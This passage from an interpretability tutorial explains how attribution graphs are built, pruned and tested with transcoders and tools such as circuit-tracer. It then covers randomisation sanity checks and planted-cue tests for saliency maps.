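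A figure for a hidden layer can separate the two kinds of information by giving each unit a row. The left side of the row shows general examples and the unit's label, with the label's author and score. The middle shows the part of the current input that activated the unit, and the right side shows a bar for the unit's signed attribution. The rows should be sorted by attribution, and a final row should give the combined attribution of all the units left out.

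## Drawing attributions between hidden features as a graph

A list of hidden units sorted by attribution shows which units raised or lowered an output, but not how the units affected one another. When a language model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", a reader may want to know whether "Texas" was an intermediate step. An attribution graph is meant to show such steps. Its nodes are tokens, learned features and outputs, and its edges show how much each node contributed directly to another on one prompt.

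*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build and draw these graphs. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, used two language models, a small research model with 18 layers and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Replacing part of the model with learned features

In each layer of a transformer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows the attention heads and processes each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues draw learned features instead of the MLPs' neurons because many of the neurons are polysemantic.

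A sparse autoencoder would supply learned features, but it only rebuilds the activations it receives. A transcoder reads the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so its features can stand in for the MLP's computation. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ as the activations entering layer $\ell$, the features' activations and the predicted MLP output are

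$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. As with a sparse autoencoder, training balances prediction error against a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token.

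Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model, which is only a rough copy of the original. For the 18-layer model, the copy's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test tokens. The test tokens were fairly hard cases that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add each transcoder's error on that prompt to its predicted MLP output, so the final output matches the original model's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that input, because the corrections are specific to it. An exact match is not evidence that the features explain the prediction, because the corrections could account for most of it.

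The local model also keeps the values from the original run for the attention weights and for the factors that rescale activations before each part of a layer. With the attention weights fixed, each head's output is a weighted sum of the information from each token. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's threshold.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of node:

| Node | What it stands for | Edges in | Edges out |
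|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A token of the prompt, as its embedding | No | Yes |
| Feature | A learned feature active at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | What the transcoder got wrong in one layer at one position | No | Yes |
| Output | A candidate for the next token, as its logit | Yes | No |

A feature that is active on three tokens appears as three nodes. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

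$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the rate at which the target's input changes with it. The weight adds up every direct route from source to target, including routes through the fixed attention heads, but not routes through other features. For token and error nodes, the edge is the effect of the node's whole vector.

Each edge weight is again activation times gradient. In an ordinary network, this method can be badly wrong when the slope changes between zero and the current activation. In the local replacement model, the slope between a source and a target's input is constant, so the weights of the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input.

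Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "Texas" feature, which gives an edge of 3. If a "state" feature contributes +1 and an error node contributes −0.5, the input to "Texas" is 3.5. This is above the feature's threshold of 1, so "Texas" has an activation of 3.5. Without "Dallas", the input would be 0.5, below the threshold, and the activation would fall to zero. The edge of 3 equals the change in the input but understates the change in the activation, which is 3.5.

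### Cutting the graph to a readable size

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by estimating how much each node influences the output along all paths, direct and indirect. They drop the signs of the edges and divide each node's incoming edges by their total, so that the shares add up to 1. They then sum over paths with the series that VTRACE uses for tokens, whose total is

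$$B = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The matrix $A$ holds the shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. For example, a graph could have three nodes: the token "Dallas", a "Texas" feature and the output "Austin".

| Edge | Value | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 4 | 1.00 |
| Dallas → Austin | 1 | 0.25 |
| Texas → Austin | 3 | 0.75 |

With the nodes in the order Dallas, Texas, Austin, the matrices are

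$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last row of $B$ gives each node's influence on "Austin". "Texas" has 0.75, and "Dallas" has 0.25 directly plus 1 × 0.75 through "Texas", a total of 1. An edge of −3 from "Texas" to "Austin" would give the same result. Influence measures how much a node matters but not whether it raised or lowered the output, so the sign shown in the figure has to come from the edges. If the graph has several outputs, the method averages the influences, weighted by each output's probability.

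Pruning first ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. If four features have influences of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the first two stay. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary.

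Two scores measure how much of a graph the features account for. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens through features alone. Suppose "Texas" above received 3 from "Dallas" and 1 from an error node. The influence of "Dallas" would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.81, and the error node would have the other 0.19, so the replacement score would be 0.81. The completeness score gives partial credit to nodes that receive some of their input from errors. It is the average share of each node's input that comes from tokens and features, with more weight on influential nodes.

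In a pruned graph, the nodes that pruning removed count as errors. These are the results for one graph, which explains how the 18-layer model completed the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group":

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The default pruning settings generally cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%. That percentage measures influence in the graph, so a model made of the remaining nodes would not necessarily give the right answer 80% of the time. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

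The type of transcoder also affects how the graph looks. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The separate transcoders produced one path with seven steps, all "Copenhagen" features passing along the same information. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But the separate transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, and the merged graph hides this. If the original model works that way, the merged graph is less faithful to it.

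### From the full graph to a diagram of "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". Even after pruning, the graph was too dense to take in at once, so they grouped nodes with similar roles into supernodes and drew each as one box.

Three features were active on "Digital". Each responds to the word in different cases and contexts, but for this prompt all that matters is that the word begins with D. All three had positive edges to the same later nodes, so they became one box, "Digital". Six features that promote an acronym with D in the right place became "say D_". The finished diagram has the prompt at the bottom and the output at the top, with three main paths between them:

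- "Digital" leads to "say D_".
- "Analytics" leads to "say _A".
- "Group" leads to a box for saying G in the last place.

These boxes promote "say DAG", partly through "say DA_", and "say DAG" promotes the output. Each group also has a direct edge to the output. Two more boxes represent being in an acronym and being in one that starts with N, the letter the prompt already supplies.

Each arrow between two boxes has a single value. To compute it, Ameisen and colleagues average the edges from the source group over the features in the target group, giving more weight to target features that receive most of their input from outside their own group. Otherwise, target features that mainly activate one another would dilute the average.

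The grouping depends on human judgement. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features that are active in similar contexts or that have similar effects or edges, depending on the claim the diagram was meant to illustrate. They tried automatic clustering, but no single method produced all the groupings they needed. They generally wanted the nodes in a group to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. Readers can check both properties against the full graph.

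A box's name can be more specific than the features inside it. In a graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the box for Michael Jordan includes features for other celebrities and some polysemantic features, one of which is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". That feature belongs in the box because of its role on this prompt, but a reader who sees only the name would expect a feature for the basketball player.

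Mistaken labels are also hard to notice. For sums of two numbers below 100, the researchers could plot a feature's activation on all 10,000 possible problems and see exactly what it does. The plots revealed numerous mistakes in labels they had based on text examples alone. For example, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. No such complete check exists for features that respond to ordinary prose.

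The simplified diagram also has no completeness score to show how much of the prediction its boxes explain. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately left out features that were necessary but uninteresting, such as those that recognise a maths problem. Readers who want to know how much is missing need the full graph, which the paper links to.

### Testing a diagram by changing features

A diagram is a hypothesis about how the original model works, because the local replacement model might produce the same output through a different mechanism. To test it, researchers change the activations of features and run the original model. In most of their tests, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the activations in a supernode by −1 and recorded the effects on later supernodes and the output.

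For the acronym, suppressing the features for each word weakened the features for its initial letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", consistent with the arrows. But suppressing "say _A" hardly changed the output. That box holds only one feature, and its effect became visible only when its activation was multiplied by −5.

The Michael Jordan diagram represents a more specific hypothesis, that one path carries "sport" and another information about Jordan. If the paths are parallel, suppressing one should affect the output but not the other path. Suppressing either one had a large effect on the prediction "basketball" and a comparatively small effect on the other supernode.

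In the best-known test, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The diagram shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. The other paths place the sum near 92, and combining this estimate with the last digit gives 95.

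When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98. The paths for size still supplied the first digit, 9, and the last digit, 8, is what 9 + 9 would give. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The tens digit stayed 9 both times, which fits the claim that separate paths handle the last digit and the size. The results do not support the more specific claim that the model adds the remaining digit to itself, which predicted the last digit correctly in one of the two cases. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking such number patterns "with a grain of salt".

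Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. An edge is the linear effect of one feature on another, so changing the first feature is almost bound to change the second as predicted. Only the knock-on effects, from the second feature to a third or to the output, really test the diagram. For the acronym, the researchers also tried several ranges of layers for each change and reported the one that suppressed the output most, which made them more likely to find an effect.

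Broader measurements depend less on such choices. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. Influence also predicted the effect on the output better than direct edges or activations did. The pruning method therefore tends to keep nodes that matter in the original model, even though it ignores signs.

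They also made the same changes to the 18-layer model and its local replacement and compared the results layer by layer. One layer after the change, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The differences grew considerably over the following layers, especially in the size of the responses. Short paths in a diagram are therefore more trustworthy than long ones, although the diagram draws both with the same arrows.

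### What the graph leaves out

Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph shows what information a head carried from one token to another but not why the head attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but omits the important step, in which attention picks out "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt".

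The graph keeps attention weights fixed, so it can leave out steps that work through attention. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, it shows that the model answered "B" because information came from the option marked B, but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct. In the acronym graph, "National" has little influence, perhaps because it acts mainly through attention. The perturbation tests also keep the attention weights fixed, so they cannot reveal these gaps.

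Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware with scrambled letters, which it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not trace the source of the refusal. Hiding error nodes would make such a figure look cleaner, but it would remove the reader's only warning that part of the computation is unexplained.

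*DifFRACT* (2026) shows what such errors can contain in an image generator. It replaced all 32 MLPs in FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders and added no corrections. The new images kept the original composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. A graph of features alone would therefore probably explain a picture's layout better than its details.

The graph shows one feature inhibiting another only if both are active. In the basketball example, the features related to basketball have negative edges to the output "football". But if one feature suppresses another completely, the second is inactive and has no node. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which features for familiar people suppress. A graph would need to include these inactive features to explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan. The researchers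 found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking at features active in at least one of the two.

In a joint review by five research organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare an attribution graph to a record of one run of a program. The graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any other two numbers. They also warn that transcoders can break up smooth structures. Other researchers found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs of addition show many separate features for particular combinations of digits. Both descriptions might predict the same answers, but they give readers very different ideas of how the model adds.

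### Tools for making graphs

In May 2025, Anthropic released the method as open-source software. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in its fellowship programme wrote the library, and the group Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, where people can make graphs in a web browser. In their review, Lindsey and colleagues counted more than 7,000 graphs made there.

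Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the library and its interface, which has four panes:

1. The first shows the whole pruned graph and lets the user change how much of it is visible.
2. The second lists the nodes with the strongest edges to and from a selected node.
3. The third shows the texts that most activate the selected feature and the tokens it promotes or suppresses.
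4. The fourth holds the nodes that the user has pinned, grouped and labelled.

The web address stores the labels and groups, so a reader can open the graph behind a published diagram and regroup the nodes. The library can also change a feature's activation and show the new output. By default it explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those already account for 95% of the probability. Users can instead explain the difference between two logits, for example to see why the model wrote "are" and not "is".

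Graphs of the same prompt can be made with different settings. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, which describes a fork of the library, lists default thresholds of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges. An example by Hanna and colleagues uses 95% for edges. A caption should therefore give both thresholds, the transcoder, and the replacement and completeness scores.

With these tools, Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas question in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The graph contained "Texas" features that led to features for saying "Austin", as well as shortcuts from "Dallas" to "Austin". Omitting the shortcuts would simplify the diagram but suggest that the model depended entirely on the "Texas" step.

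Until recently, few groups could train their own cross-layer transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents an open library that trained one for Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B model in 17 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. Its graphs for that model and for GPT-2 reach replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. These scores also depend on how many features are active per token, so they are comparable between transcoders only when that number is similar.

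### Grouping features automatically

Annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, gave the task to a language model, GPT-5 mini. It first writes a short description of each feature from five texts that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the descriptions in three steps:

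1. It proposes named groups for the 50 most influential features.
2. It assigns the remaining features to these groups, or leaves them out, and occasionally adds a group.
3. It merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

A graph of 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents to annotate, and one of about 585 features costs about 60 cents.

Patel and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. In 97 of the graphs, the method produced a supernode for the right state or country. In two others, the relevant features were present but the method did not group them, and in the last, the pruned graph contained no such features. In Gemma 2 2B, doubling the activations of the supernodes tended to raise the probability of the correct capital, and setting them to zero tended to lower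 it.

The perturbations show that the groups affect the answer, but the score of 97 may overstate how well the method works. GPT-5 mini receives the question and can probably supply the fact that Dallas is in Texas, so it can work out what to look for. Its instructions also include preserving intermediate reasoning steps. In a test on arithmetic, where the useful groups are less obvious, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

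Patel and colleagues also compared their groups with groups people had made for 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In another, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features.

| Groups | Picking the feature | Picking the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
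| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The automatic method groups features by their descriptions, and the feature test gives higher scores to groups whose descriptions are alike. People may group features because they have the same role in the graph, as with the features for "Digital", but this would not raise their score on the test. On the texts, where the automatic method has less of an advantage, it and people did equally well. The method also ignores the edges, the layers and the positions of the features in the prompt, so it cannot determine whether two features with similar descriptions have the same role.

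*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by their behaviour instead. The method runs a small set of prompts about the relevant concepts, records how each feature responds, and uses fixed thresholds to give the feature one of four roles. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. A researcher can trace each assignment to the threshold that produced it and edit the result, which is harder with a language model's judgement.

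When annotation takes little effort, researchers can also search for unusual graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had another language model select ten, and found two interesting. In one, the model continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph contained groups for rivers although the prompt does not mention water, and the model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". This suggests that the model was already planning to name a river, but the researchers did not report a perturbation test for this case.

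### Do the features match the original model?

Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders gave better graphs than neurons on all their measures, even after they set weakly active neurons to zero. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski questioned how much the transcoders add. They examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features closely copy a single neuron, with nearly the same input and output weights. In the later layers of several models, these "neuron features" made up around half or more of all feature activations. For all but one of the transcoders, they made up at least 40% of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers.

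The other features are a greater concern for anyone reading a graph. When the researchers retrained transcoders from different random starts, mainly the neuron features came back. The others varied more, and their weights stayed closer to their random starting values. They also did not match the MLP's Jacobian, which gives the rate at which each output changes with each input. A path through such a feature may therefore misrepresent how the original MLP would respond to a change, and the feature might be missing from a graph made with a retrained transcoder.

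Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model from the most active neurons and trained one linear correction. This model's predicted probabilities were closer to the original model's than those of a transcoder-based replacement, although the transcoders reproduced the MLPs' outputs more accurately. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't by itself show that a transcoder has captured what the model uses.

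Neurons' weaker activations were harder to interpret than those of transcoder features, though their strongest ones were about as easy. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder feature that best detected a phrase had that phrase in its top example 75.6% of the time, while the neuron that best detected it almost never did. Neurons had worse replacement scores for attribution graphs than Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, but no worse than another common type of transcoder.

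When a graph supports an important claim, its maker can check whether each key feature copies a neuron and whether a similar feature appears in a second transcoder. They can also graph the same prompt using neurons instead of features. If the "Texas" step appears in the neuron graph and in the graphs from both transcoders, and suppressing it changes the answer, the claim no longer depends on the features of a single transcoder.

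## Testing whether a saliency map depends on the model

The outline of a bird is already in a photograph as a line where the brightness changes sharply, and an edge detector can find that line without using a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared edge-detector pictures with saliency maps for Inception v3, an image classifier, and found some of them strikingly similar. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient, produced the closest match. Someone who expects the classifier to use the bird could take either a saliency map or an edge-detector picture of its outline as confirmation.

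Even an untrained network can produce edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform patch of sky, the filter gives the same output everywhere, so all the pixels have the same gradient. At the edge of a wing, some of the nine values of $a$ switch and the gradient changes. The outline can therefore appear in the map even if the filter is random.

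The outline in the map could come from the photograph or from what the model learned. Researchers cannot tell which by inspecting the map, so they keep the photograph the same and change the model.

### Randomising weights and shuffling labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. The parameter randomisation test destroys what the network has learned, one layer at a time:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
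2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map again for the same image.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain. Inception v3 takes 17 stages.
4. Compare the map from each stage with the original.

In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the others trained, to see which layers a map depends on.

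In the label randomisation test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95% of them. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the map for a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map does not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

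One way to compare two maps is rank correlation, which sorts the pixels by attribution in each map and compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders agree and about 0 if they are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues computed it for both signed values and magnitudes. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and a measure based on the directions of edges.

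Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, since their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation. Their maps hardly changed on any network or dataset when the weights were random. For example, the guided backpropagation map for a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray was practically indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights.

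Integrated gradients and gradient times input neither clearly passed nor clearly failed. The outline of the bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the magnitudes stayed high. But the rank correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers.

### When the signs change and the magnitudes do not

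Four made-up attributions show how both results can be true:

| Pixel | Trained network | Random network | Magnitude in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +3 | 3 |
| B | −3 | +3 | 3 |
| C | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The magnitudes are identical, so their rank correlation is 1. The signed values have a rank correlation of 0, because A and B are at opposite ends of the ranking for the trained network but tied for the random one. A map of magnitudes would look the same for both networks, but on a diverging colour scale, B and C would change colour between them.

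Whether these attributions pass the test therefore depends on how they are plotted. Captum's plotting function drops the sign by default, so its default figure of integrated gradients may look much the same for a trained network and an untrained one. A low correlation between the two networks' signed values does not show that such a figure depends on the model, because the figure leaves out the signs.

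The magnitudes stay similar because both methods multiply the gradients by the image, or by its difference from the baseline, so the image's light and dark areas appear in the map even if the gradients are random. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random numbers instead of gradients, the image's structure dominated the result, especially for mostly black images.

In an earlier workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues compared only the magnitudes of attributions and concluded that attributions lack sensitivity to a model's parameters. Sundararajan and Taly replied that the analysis had produced this result by ignoring the signs and by including pixels whose integrated gradients attributions must be zero whatever the network does.

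The images were handwritten digits of 784 pixels, nearly 80% of them black. With a black baseline, these black pixels get an attribution of exactly zero for every network, and the shared zeros raise the rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly took two lists of random positive numbers and set the same half of the entries to zero in both. The rank correlation between the lists rose above 0.8, although the remaining numbers were unrelated.

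With black pixels left out, the correlation between magnitudes dropped sharply after the output layer was randomised, and then stayed at about 0.4. Multiplying the same images by random numbers gave an average correlation of 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the image, not the network. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to 0.0.

Sundararajan and Taly also printed the sum of the attributions under each map. By completeness, this sum follows the score of the original class. It approached zero as they randomised the network, but the maps did not show this because the software scaled each one to its own minimum and maximum. On a shared scale, the maps for the randomised networks might have looked paler.

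Sundararajan and Taly's reply covers only integrated gradients on handwritten digits. Photographs have few pixels that exactly match the baseline, so shared zeros cannot explain why the bird stayed visible in Inception's maps, but multiplying by the image can. The two sides largely agree on the numbers but disagree about whether to blame the attribution method or the way people draw its results. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at the pictures and not the numbers, and that nobody knew at the time how viewers interpret the difference between maps from the trained and random networks.

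### Why a bigger change is not a better score

Many researchers went on to rank attribution methods by the parameter test, treating a larger change in the saliency map as a sign of a better method. Later work gives several reasons not to rank methods this way.

The result can depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a random network may also respond mostly to the digit, so the two maps could look alike and both be correct. They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to use something that a random one would not pick out. In one task, they pasted two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The guided backpropagation map for the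 trained network highlighted only the espresso, while the map for an untrained network highlighted both halves.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient thus both passed on these tasks. The evidence is a set of example maps that the researchers judged by eye, and it does not remove the problem with the X-ray. It does show that a method that fails on ordinary photographs does not necessarily ignore the model everywhere. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that a carefully designed test may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones.

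Noise is another problem. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a map of pure noise gets an almost perfect score. One factor in SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as completely different. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps to explain why they do so well on the test.

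Randomising from the top down also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues consider two equally large groups of activations that feed a neuron with random weights, one group at least ten times as strong as the other. They prove that when the strong group's contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is at most about 3%. Randomising one layer of ResNet-34 changed the maps little because the model itself had changed little. Its skip connections carry signals around each layer, and its class scores before and after randomisation were clearly correlated.

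Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test, which replaces the highest-ranked regions of an image with blurred copies and records how far the prediction falls. They included layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backward and divides it among the units of each layer. LRP and guided backpropagation scored badly on randomisation but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on occlusion. Several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP, but their mathematical points do not depend on which method they favour. They accept that a map should change when the model does. They advise using the randomisation test only to establish whether randomisation has an effect, and not to compare two methods that both pass.

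*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tries to repair the test. One version averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. This made the gradient maps look much less changed by randomisation, as Binder's argument predicts. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 for another.

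Their other version does not compare maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network and measures how much the map's complexity $\xi$ rises:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random}) - \xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}.$$

Complexity here is the entropy of a histogram of the attributions, which is high when the values spread over many bins. If it rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. A method that returns noise for every network scores about zero, so noise no longer improves a method's score. But the score rests on the assumption that a network with random weights should have a more complex map, which may not hold for every method and architecture.

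### How researchers use the tests now

The tests remain in common use, mostly as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a reporting checklist that includes the result of at least one of the two randomisation tests. It advises against strong claims about a model's reasoning if the method hardly responds to the model's parameters. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder's criticism but still runs the test as one diagnostic among others. For the SplitLRP method, the rank correlation stayed at about 1.00 after the researchers randomised the last three layers of the network. Some similarity is expected when only the top layers change, but those layers turn features into class scores, so a map that hardly depends on them cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

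The choice of similarity measure still matters. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a transformer's built-in map barely changed after randomisation when measured by cosine similarity (0.963), but the rank correlation between the two maps was negative, and the overlap between their top 10% of patches was 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps with positive values of similar size. For example, (5, 6, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 6, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although they rank the patches in opposite orders. For the Hindered Transformer, the network whose map adds up to the class score, Jeanneret and colleagues likewise found more similarity after randomisation with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation.

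Some summaries of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* are also imprecise. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the stability of saliency maps under parameter randomisation as a failure of attribution. The original paper found this stability for guided backpropagation and for the magnitudes of integrated gradients, but not for plain gradients or Grad-CAM.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and adds a test that shuffles the image's pixels. The map should change when the image becomes unrecognisable. But an edge detector, which doesn't use the model, would also pass the shuffling test, so that test can't replace randomising the model.

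*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this idea to every interpretability method, arguing that researchers should run the whole analysis on networks that have learned nothing and compare the results. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently significant brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests. The same concern applies to hidden layers, since other researchers have found apparently interpretable sparse autoencoder features in randomly initialised transformers.

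This kind of control can give a $p$-value. Suppose the map for a trained network puts 60% of its total magnitude on the bird, and none of the maps for 20 randomised versions of the network puts more than 35% there. The $p$-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If several of the random networks also reach 60%, the concentration on the bird is not evidence of anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such a test a low bar and also suggests harder comparisons, such as partially trained networks or networks with a single randomised block.

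### Planting a cue with a known position

A saliency map can depend on the model and still be wrong about it. To test whether a map is right, researchers can design the training data so that they know what the correct map should show. For example, they might stamp a small mark on every training photograph of one class and train a classifier on the data. Before looking at any map, they add the mark to photographs of other classes and remove it from photographs of the marked class. If the prediction follows the mark, the model relies on it, and a correct map should highlight it.

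A simple score is the share of the map's total attribution magnitude that falls on the mark. If the mark covers 2% of the image, a map that spreads attribution evenly scores 2%, so 3% is hardly better than an even spread and 40% is a clear success.

Yona and Greenfeld compared saliency maps from two networks given the same images. They added a rectangle or an empty circle to some handwritten digits, and trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. Both were 99% accurate. A correct map highlights the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. An edge detector cannot pass this test, because it would draw both objects both times. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted the right object in the examples shown.

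Testing a map against a known answer requires a specially trained network, and a method that finds an obvious mark in that network may miss a subtle texture in the network that the figure is about. Some answers also have no position. When the network correctly classifies an image as containing no added shape, its evidence is the absence of a shape, so no particular pixel is the right one to colour. A planted cue tests whether the map contains the answer, and the next section covers whether people notice it.

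### Deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest

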